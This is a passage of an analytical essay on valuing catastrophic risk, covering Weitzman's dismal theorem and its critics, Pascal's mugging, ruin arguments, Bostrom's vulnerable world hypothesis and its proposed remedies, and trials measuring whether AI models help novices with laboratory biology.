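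He also argues that the theorem holds only if the tails are very fat or people are very averse to risk. To test this, he collected ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, and declines of more than half occurred in about 1.1% of country-years. But declines became rarer with size quickly enough that, by his calculation, the theorem would hold only if η were about 4 or more. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but those countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. The data include no global catastrophe, in which that help would not be available.

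Nordhaus adds that the theorem does not include policy choices. If people can't change the probability of the worst outcomes, those outcomes don't affect the choice, however bad they are. The decision whether to build a technology depends on how much building it would change the probability of extreme losses.

In an earlier version of the critique, Nordhaus also argued that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over other remote disasters. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that only about half a dozen dangers are serious candidates, including pandemics, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation, strangelets and runaway computer systems. He says that each may deserve its own rough estimate, and that their existence is no reason to ignore climate change. He considers asteroids less worrying because astronomers know a lot about their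 orbits and past collisions.

Weitzman agrees that analysts can easily remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but he replies that the result is then a large finite number that depends on where they put the limit. This reply is convincing, as the table of values for λ shows. He also argues that a policy-maker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one. With his two warming curves, equal credence gives a 0.7% chance of at least 10°C, which is half the fat-tailed estimate and 10,000 times the thin-tailed one.

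### How should a society value catastrophe?

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, examines which objections a revised theorem could avoid. Some critics point out that the infinite value applies only to the first tiny transfer of consumption to the future. If people could set aside a tenth of today's consumption in a store that was certain to survive, future consumption could never fall below that tenth, and there would be no reason to save everything. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that such a store exists. Cutting emissions, for example, makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't guarantee a minimum level of future consumption. He finds that if the cuts don't make the tail thinner, expected welfare can be minus infinity under every policy. With Nordhaus's formula for climate damage and one plausible distribution of warming, this happens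 whenever η is above 1.5.

He also considers the objections to fat tails inconclusive. The statistical argument is weaker than Weitzman suggests, because another standard way of representing ignorance gives a thin tail. But limiting the possible warming does not necessarily limit the damage. Under the usual damage formulas, people would still be consuming something when the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption could fall to zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature would again make the expected loss infinite under the standard utility function with η at 1 or more.

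The objection Millner accepts concerns the utility function. The mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for any unbounded utility function, there is a gamble with no finite expected utility. Millner therefore considers functions that stay finite even at zero consumption. He argues that sufficiently unlikely events then cannot change which policy is best. But how unlikely they have to be depends on the limit. If the worst outcome is worth minus 100 million in the worked example, a one-in-a-million risk is still enough to forbid building.

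Even if every individual's utility is bounded, the total for society might not be. Suppose that one tenth of people value a catastrophe at −10, one hundredth value it at −100, and so on. Each group contributes −1 to the average, so the average falls without limit as groups are added, the same problem as with the losses at the start of this section. A real population is finite, so its average would be finite too, but a few extremely risk-averse people could determine it. Millner uses a continuous version of this example to show that modest spending on asteroid defence is weak evidence of what society would pay.

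Millner also points out that the model leaves out changes in population. It treats a catastrophe as everyone surviving on almost nothing, which is absurd if most or all of them would die. He prefers to set a fixed level of well-being, above that of a life barely worth living, and add up how far each person is above or below it. A world with nobody in it is then worth 0, so the loss from extinction equals the value of the future it prevents. That loss is infinite only if the future could have been infinitely good.

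### Pascal's mugging

The same difficulty arises outside economics. In a story by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But if Pascal gives the promise a probability of one in 10^15 and maximizes expected value, the mugger can get the wallet by promising a reward worth more than 10^15 times as much.

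Pascal could answer that larger promises are less believable. If he assigns a probability of 1/N² to receiving a reward of N, larger offers have a lower expected value, and the mugger fails. If the probability he assigns falls more slowly than 1/N, a large enough offer will persuade him. A critic of a technology could likewise claim that it has a 10^-30 chance of preventing 10^52 future lives, the largest of Bostrom's estimates, for an expected loss of 10^22 lives.

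In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than a guaranteed good if the prize is large enough. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to reject. Suppose a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 10,000 trades, the person has about a one-in-22,000 chance of an immensely long life and will otherwise die at once. Further trades can make the chance as small as anyone likes.

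Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, every trade is worth making. Under a timid one, at some point even a vastly larger gain does not justify a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive one, each trade is an improvement, but it does not follow that the last ticket is better than the first. Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless answer because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

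### What each way out costs

Someone with bounded utility can refuse the mugger. Suppose the value of N good lives is N/(N + 1 million), which can never exceed 1. A one-in-a-billion chance of creating any number of good lives, starting from none, is then worth less than one life for certain. But someone who follows this rule will also be timid about large gains. They will prefer a billion good lives for certain to a 99.8% chance of a trillion, because a billion is already worth 0.999 and a trillion is worth less than 1.

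It also makes choices depend on people nobody can affect, which is one of Wilkinson's objections. Under the same formula, a planner would save a million people for certain rather than take a 50% chance of saving ten million. But if a billion other people were living good lives on a planet beyond anyone's reach, the planner would take the gamble. A bound on each person's utility from their own consumption avoids this problem, and the economist Charles Jones finds that it can greatly reduce the danger people should accept for faster growth. However, such a bound does not limit the value of adding more people.

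Ignoring very small probabilities also stops the mugger, and it lets someone care about large numbers without limit. But a plausibility threshold is difficult to set, and decisions change abruptly at it. Suppose an official ignores risks below one in a million and uses a λ of a billion in Weitzman's formula. The official would give up 99.9% of consumption to remove a risk of 1.1 in a million but nothing to remove a risk of 0.9 in a million. A slight revision to an estimate that is mostly guesswork could therefore reverse the decision.

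Giving up transitivity also has a drawback. A person who makes all the devil's trades and then pays to get the first ticket back can repeat the cycle, paying each time.

Bounded utility seems the easiest of these remedies to defend in economic models, where there is little reason to think that one person's poverty or death is infinitely bad. It is less convincing when applied to the number of lives at stake. Ignoring tiny probabilities may be a reasonable practical rule for claims without evidence, but it cannot justify ignoring a well-supported one-in-a-million risk to the whole world.

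### Repeated exposure to ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and their co-authors argue for precaution without assuming infinite utilities. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who risks everything on each bet will probably lose it all eventually, even if every bet is favourable on average. If each exposure has a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n.

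| Risk of each exposure | Ruin after 1,000 exposures | Ruin after 5,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 |

The argument is a good reason not to judge each dangerous project in isolation. A society that accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction whenever the benefits look attractive will probably not survive a few thousand such decisions. But ruin becomes nearly certain only if the exposures continue and the risk does not fall quickly enough. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many exposures follow. Introducing a technology may also be a single exposure, in which case the chance of ruin is p, the risk of that one exposure.

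Staying as we are can also expose us to a repeated risk. A 0.1% risk of disaster each year adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 years. If a technology would remove that risk but building it carried a one-time 1% risk of disaster, the ruin argument would favour building it.

In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read accepts that precautions have dangers too, but argues that knowing little strengthens the case for precaution because the worst case could be worse than people suppose. He argues for acting without detailed models in situations with a "relatively small upside and open-endedly large downside". Burning more fossil fuel may fit that description, but a technology that might cure most diseases or prevent other catastrophes does not.

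### When the gains have no limit either

Suppose that, for every positive whole number k, a technology has a probability of 10^-k of bringing a gain of 10^k and the same probability of bringing a loss of that size. Each possible gain then adds 1 to the expected utility, and each possible loss subtracts 1. Pairing each gain with the loss of the same size gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on, which suggests a total of zero. Counting two gains for every loss makes the total grow without limit, and counting two losses for every gain makes it fall without limit. No order is the correct one, so building has no expected utility, finite or infinite, and the rule of maximizing expected utility cannot rank it against not building.

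Weitzman's model avoids this problem because its utility function limits the value of gains but not of losses. With η at 2 and no cap, utility is −1/C, so raising consumption from 1 to any higher level adds less than 1 to utility, while cutting it from 1 to 0.01 subtracts 99. This is reasonable for one person's consumption, since people can use only so much wealth, but much less reasonable if the gains are additional lives. Bostrom's 10^52 future lives give us equal reason to fear extinction and to want any technology that might make those lives possible.

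The mugger can therefore argue for building as easily as against it. A promoter could claim that the technology has a 10^-30 chance of making 10^52 lives possible, and the critic could claim that it has the same chance of preventing them. The two claims would cancel out, but if the promoter then raised the probability to 10^-29, building would come out ahead by 9 × 10^22 expected lives, even though neither side had any evidence.

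## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

The rules for precaution and expected utility apply to one technology at a time, once people suspect it could be dangerous. In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom asks where technological development as a whole is heading. A civilization that keeps inventing may eventually invent something it cannot survive under its present institutions, and it may not recognize the danger beforehand.

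### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise technology policy. He uses "technology" broadly enough to include scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organizing institutions.

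Inventions have destroyed societies before, but usually not the ones that made them. Bostrom's example is the European ships and weapons that devastated the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia. The closest cases he gives of a society destroying itself are local ones, such as Easter Island, whose people may have caused their own collapse by cutting down their forests.

In the simplest version of the urn, the colour of each ball is unknown until it is drawn. Bostrom adds realism by supposing that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour, that strings tie some balls together, and that many people reach in at once. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* suggests that some white balls also lighten the colour of the balls still in the urn. Advances in medicine, for example, have made a man-made pandemic less dangerous. This correction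 is useful because, if the colours were fixed, anyone who kept drawing from an urn containing a black ball would eventually draw it. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that people could find the black balls and leave them in the urn.

### Easy nukes

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes one fact of nuclear history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

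Szilard would have struggled to keep the secret. Other physicists would have stopped publishing only if he told them why, and telling them would have spread the knowledge. If the government had banned nuclear physics, people would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating the materials would have meant taking away glass, metal and batteries everywhere.

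In Bostrom's optimistic version, explosions ruin many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance, without electricity or glass. In his pessimistic version, law and order collapse, and the fighting stops only when nobody can put together another bomb. The danger returns as soon as a recovering society relearns how to make glass and electricity.

Physics rules out this particular bomb, but people cannot easily tell in advance what else it rules out. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so nuclear weapons must be expensive for other reasons. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never see one. But magnesium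 burns in carbon dioxide, and once they knew enough chemistry to light the sand, the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but if it works, the planet would be vulnerable long before its inhabitants had any reason to suspect it.

### The hypothesis

Informally, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

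1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

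The default condition is a matter of degree, and it describes individuals as well as states. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders. A murderer today can kill only a limited number of people, but the same gap in policing would matter far more if any murderer could destroy a city.

The hypothesis doesn't specify a date, and the dangerous capabilities could come from several inventions together. It could also be true without devastation occurring. For example, someone might think the hypothesis is 50% likely to be true and that, if it is, there is a 40% chance the world will acquire the dangerous capabilities without having changed enough. Even if devastation were certain in that case, its overall probability by this route would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

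### How bad is devastation?

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. In a world of 8 billion people, 15% is 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The economic threshold is also beyond anything on record. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

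He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. For example, people who distrust surveillance might accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions, and people who value national sovereignty might give it up to avoid a nuclear holocaust.

Bostrom also describes a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. The ordinary version includes disasters that people could recover from, so it is more likely to be true but gives less reason to accept extreme remedies.

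### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by how the devastation comes about. The table gives his main example of each and the remedy that addresses it most directly.

| Type | Cause of devastation | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few individuals or small groups with very unusual motives | Easy nukes | Preventive policing |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors with ordinary motives | Safe first strike | Global governance |
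| Type-2b | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight harm | Worse global warming | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement |
| Type-0 | Responsible people who do not see the danger | Surprising strangelets | Caution and better risk assessment |

### Type-1: destruction becomes easy

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization. The more destructive a single attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still create this vulnerability. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it produces a disease that kills billions, civilization would probably last only a few years. Both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo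 and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, though he does not derive this figure from data. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or wanting to see what would happen. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion people has about 8,000 of them. Whether they can devastate the world depends on how many of them get the weapon and how much damage each can do.

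The next table shows how many attacks it would take to kill 1.2 billion people. It also shows how many people would need access to the weapon to produce that many attacks on average, if one in a million of them attacks once and succeeds.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | People with access |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,000 | 12 billion (more than the world has) |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1.2 billion |
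| 100 million | 12 | 12 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 million |

If one attack is enough to cause a catastrophe and each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the chance of a catastrophe is about 63% when a million people have access and about 1% when 10,000 do. Restricting access can therefore work well while a technology still requires a specialized laboratory, and Bostrom suggests screening the people who work in such places. Restricting access stops working once anyone can use the technology with ordinary materials.

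These figures treat the people with access as a random sample of humanity. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) similarly separates the number of parties that hold a civilization-ending technology from the chance that each will trigger it, deliberately or by accident. But the two numbers can be connected, because some people might learn the necessary skills in order to end civilization, and a thousand of them may be more dangerous than a million people who have the technology for other reasons.

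Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die, so the authorities would have to stop attacks in advance. If each attack killed a million people, police would have to stop about 85% of the 8,000 attackers to keep the death toll to 1.2 billion. If a single attacker could kill everyone, stopping 99.9% would still leave eight who could. Bostrom therefore thinks that protection against the worst Type-1 cases would require near-perfect surveillance in every country.

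Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with destructive motives would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He assumes so much uncertainty about how destructive a new technology would be that one attacker might be about as likely to be able to kill ten million people as a hundred million or a billion. A group of 8,000 would-be attackers would have to be halved about 13 times to leave one. If the number of attackers needed for devastation is equally likely to fall within any of those 13 steps, one halving removes about 8% of the risk.

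Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about what makes someone join the residual. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of the residual's members, so limiting totalitarianism would shrink the group. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a large reduction would leave most of the Type-1 risk in place. The reduction could matter more in the early years of a technology, when few people can use it.

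### Type-2a: powerful actors have reasons to destroy

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, such as governments, have the means to devastate civilization and incentives to use those means, even if none of them wants that outcome. Bostrom's example is a nuclear arms race in which the side that strikes first can avoid retaliation. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could probably have retaliated after a surprise attack, partly because submarines were hard to find. He imagines instead a world in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and one explosion can destroy other weapons over a much wider area.

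Suppose, for illustration, that a country loses 100 if its rival strikes it, 10 from fallout and economic disruption if it strikes first and the rival can't retaliate, and nothing if neither side strikes. If it thinks the chance of being struck is q, its expected loss from waiting is 100q, so striking first is better when q is above 10%. Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, which gives both more reason to be afraid. If the victim can retaliate, a country that strikes first also loses 100, so waiting is never worse.

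The danger here comes from governments themselves, so domestic policing would not solve it. Bostrom thinks stronger control over their populations could even make wars between states worse. The governments lack a way to bind each other, such as an authority that could order them to dismantle their weapons and inspect the results. Changing motives is more promising here than in Type-1, because only a few actors have to change. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

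### Type-2b: small harms add up

In a Type-2b vulnerability, the combined actions of many people could cause a disaster, even if no single person or country could cause one alone. Bostrom imagines a world where greenhouse gases warm the Earth by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C, fossil fuels are cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy is harder to develop. People would drive and use electricity for the same reasons they do now, but their combined emissions could devastate civilization.

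He also describes an action that saves each person some fraction of their annual income and devastates civilization if half the world does it. In a world of 8 billion, each person would contribute about one four-billionth of the amount needed. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half the population. He bases this on how little most people give to global charity, though people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2% instead of 1%, the change would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

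Intensive surveillance is usually unnecessary in these cases. Emissions take years to accumulate, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and a few who escape punishment do little harm. Getting enough countries to adopt and enforce the rules is harder, because each would prefer that the others make the cuts.

### Type-0: a hidden danger

In a Type-0 vulnerability, even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead with a technology because they would wrongly believe that its benefits outweighed its costs. Physicists had to consider whether there was a hidden danger before the Trinity test, and the Castle Bravo test showed that they could overlook an important reaction. Bostrom's clearest example is a collider experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into strange matter, although he considers the chance of this completely negligible.

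Competition can turn a similar accident into a Type-2a case. Suppose that in 1945 physicists had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have wanted to wait but knowingly accepted the risk for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom thinks a race to develop artificial intelligence far more capable than people could likewise force the leading developer to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

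Better risk assessment is the natural remedy for a hidden danger, but it helps only if people act on what they find and nobody less careful goes ahead later. Type-0 vulnerabilities also fit awkwardly with the rest of the hypothesis because, by definition, even well-coordinated actors would make the same mistake. Stronger policing and world governance would protect them only if they also made people investigate more thoroughly.

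### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a later article by Bostrom and van der Merwe for general readers, takes the same position. Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. Even if a cheap invention wiped out humanity, that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arise even if the world remains semi-anarchic, and he sees a range of positions between the two.

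Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising" and thinks that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing or avoiding particular lines of work, such as developing cheaper ways to enrich uranium. He considers stronger governance partly because it could make it safe for science to continue. Even so, critics sometimes say he wants to halt research. Reason (2025) quotes the investor Peter Thiel as telling an audience that Bostrom and others "argue for world government to stop science".

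The claim that Bostrom recommends mass surveillance is closer to the text. Business Insider (2019) ran a headline about an Oxford philosopher who thinks it "might be the only way to save humanity from doom", and a Futurism writer said he was "proposing" such a system. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* cites better evidence, the summary of policy implications at the start of Bostrom's paper. He writes there that a general ability to deal with technology that makes mass destruction easy would require constant worldwide surveillance, in some scenarios before the technology exists.

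Bostrom describes what protection would require but does not conclude that it is worth having. He mentions that surveillance could entrench despots and that a harmful ideology could capture a world government, but he does not weigh these dangers against the benefits. He claims only that the hypothesis gives people a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He adds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It should therefore count about five times as much for someone who thinks the hypothesis is 50% likely as for someone who thinks it is 10% likely.

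## Is the world vulnerable, and what would follow?

Nobody can directly measure how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. The record of past inventions is some evidence, and so are experiments on whether it is becoming easier for individuals to cause mass harm, but both leave a lot of room for disagreement.

### What a record without a black ball shows

Suppose each draw from the urn has a 0.1% chance of producing a black ball, independently of the others. The chance that a thousand draws produce none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. If the chance per draw were one in a million, the chance of at least one in a thousand draws would be only about 0.1%.

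Nobody knows the true rate of black balls, or even how to count the draws, since a smartphone could count as one invention or as several hundred. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, suggests that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. But anyone who counts past draws that finely has to count future ones the same way, and at that rate, 500 million more draws would bring a 63% chance of at least one black ball.

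The record so far rules out only high rates. If humanity has made a thousand draws, a rate of 0.3% would have had about a 95% chance of producing a black ball, so the true rate is probably lower. How much lower depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone who had treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should now put the chance of a black ball in the next thousand draws at about 50%. Someone who had given an even chance to there being no black balls at all, and spread the other half evenly over the possible rates, should put it at about 0.05%, a thousand times lower, based on the same record.

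The rate may also be rising. For most of history nobody could kill billions of people quickly, so most of the historical record is weak evidence about the rate in an age of nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Survivorship bias is a smaller problem here than for colliders, because a disaster at Bostrom's threshold would leave most people alive to record it.

Near misses are also some evidence that the world is vulnerable. Bostrom cites a study of nuclear near misses that put the chance of the superpowers avoiding nuclear war at less than 50%. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in war. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of nuclear war was always very low. If the higher estimates are right, humanity came close to devastation with a technology that Bostrom counts as a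 grey ball.

Real draws from the urn are neither independent nor blind, as refinements of the model allow. *Enlightenment Values* points out that strict independence would rule out Bostrom's own remedies, because nothing people invented or organized could make later inventions safer. People can foresee some dangers, but less reliably the further ahead they look. According to the essay, probably no one working on early quantum mechanics could have predicted its part in nuclear war. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how small risks add up and is not a forecast.

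### Is mass harm getting easier?

A Type-1 vulnerability would require individuals or small groups to become able to do enormous damage. Many people expect this first in biology, and some worry that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could replace years of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that modelled the making of a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

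| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The difference was not statistically significant, and both experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected AI to help much more. But so few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Participants with AI did get further through most of the intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against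 a modest one.

The models often made mistakes that novices could not recognize. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

AI helps novices more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices written questions and programming tasks. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that novices with AI answered about 17% correctly, compared with 5% for those without it, and notes that 17% is low. On a separate test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices using AI thus did much worse than the models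 could do alone, which fits the laboratory results.

It is hard to tell which way the laboratory result is biased. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they tested the tasks separately, so participants did not have to carry out a whole project. But the models are now more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. There seems to be no comparable trial of models from 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect, and recommends running them every six months.

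Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI help for experts matters more and will come first. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have already used AI to write complete working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. But novices matter to the hypothesis because they far outnumber experts. Laboratories can also screen the people they employ.

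Even a large effect on skills might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely. This is a collective opinion, not a measurement, but it makes sense if other obstacles would remain and some outbreaks would come from accidents. Overall, the evidence suggests that the AI models of 2025 had not created a Type-1 vulnerability in biology. It barely weakens the hypothesis itself, which specifies no date and covers more than lone attackers.

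### Four routes to stability

If the hypothesis is true, people could still avoid devastation. Bostrom lists four ways to do so: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks only the last two could protect against most kinds of black ball, including those nobody has foreseen.

Bostrom favours slowing particular lines of work, which can allow time for protection to arrive. Researchers sometimes say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that their effort would be wasted if it didn't bring the discovery forward. Bringing it forward by even a month can matter when every month without a defence is dangerous. But selective restraint doesn't address dangers people fail to recognize, and it gives only temporary relief if attack remains easier than defence.

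As noted earlier, changing people's motives may not be enough, because a single remaining attacker may still be able to cause a catastrophe. Other measures work against some technologies but not others. Neither secrecy nor control of materials, for example, would have stopped easy nukes. Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom suspects that the dispute over whether to publish certain bird flu studies drew more attention to them than publication would have.

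Preventive policing and global governance each address risks that the other leaves open. A government that could watch every citizen might still start a war, and a treaty between governments is of little use if they can't stop individuals. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its population, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would leave every other country exposed. Bostrom thinks some authority would then have to make that country comply. For this purpose alone, he notes, one dominant superpower would do as well as a world government.

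Bostrom doubts that people would have time to wait for a specific danger to appear before accepting any of this. Governments have known about the danger of nuclear war for decades and have still disarmed only partially. They did better with the ozone layer, which he accepts as a counterexample. A discovery in biology might leave only days between its publication and the first attack, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving most of its powers unused.

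### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates near-perfect policing with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could misuse the system.

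He writes that if the cost of monitoring everyone fell to about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate. He thinks monitoring at that price would probably save money overall by reducing ordinary crime.

The system's errors could be harder to accept than its expense. If it caught all of the roughly 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual but also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of everybody else, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support locking up innocent people in that proportion after a few great cities had been destroyed. Persuading the public before any attack would be much harder, but he thinks the system might have to be ready by then.

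### Could the remedy become a lasting tyranny?

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that surveillance and world government could themselves produce lasting tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and adds that people with unpopular beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous, and that whoever captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Today people under a bad government can at least see how others live, and some can leave.

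Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and could release only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and that even an increased risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. The proposed safeguards have not been tried on this scale, and Bostrom leaves open how likely they are to work. The argument for starting in calm times is persuasive only if a panicked government would otherwise build such a system, and if later governments would respect the limits set by the first.

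The comparison also depends on how permanent each disaster would be. Suppose the system would lower the chance of devastation from 20% to 5% but add a 3% chance of permanent world tyranny. It would then remove five times as much risk of disaster as it adds. But civilization could recover from many of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation. If only one in ten would permanently ruin humanity's future, the system would remove 1.5 percentage points of existential risk and add 3. It would still probably save a great many lives. People who care most about the long-term future might therefore reject a system that people who care most about the present generation would accept.

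### The record of governments

*Enlightenment Values* argues more broadly that governments are among the main causes of mass death. It notes that states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. By its figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. The essay also predicts that a world state, to stay in power, would crush dissent, suppress inventions that might create rival centres of wealth, and develop new weapons for its own use.

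Readers have reasonably complained that the essay misreads Bostrom. It treats the Panopticon as his plan, although he offers it only as an illustration. Some of its predictions are also speculative, such as its suggestion that at least 15% of people would strongly resist a world state and that the state might execute them. Strong surveillance could be temporary or cover only a few dangerous activities.

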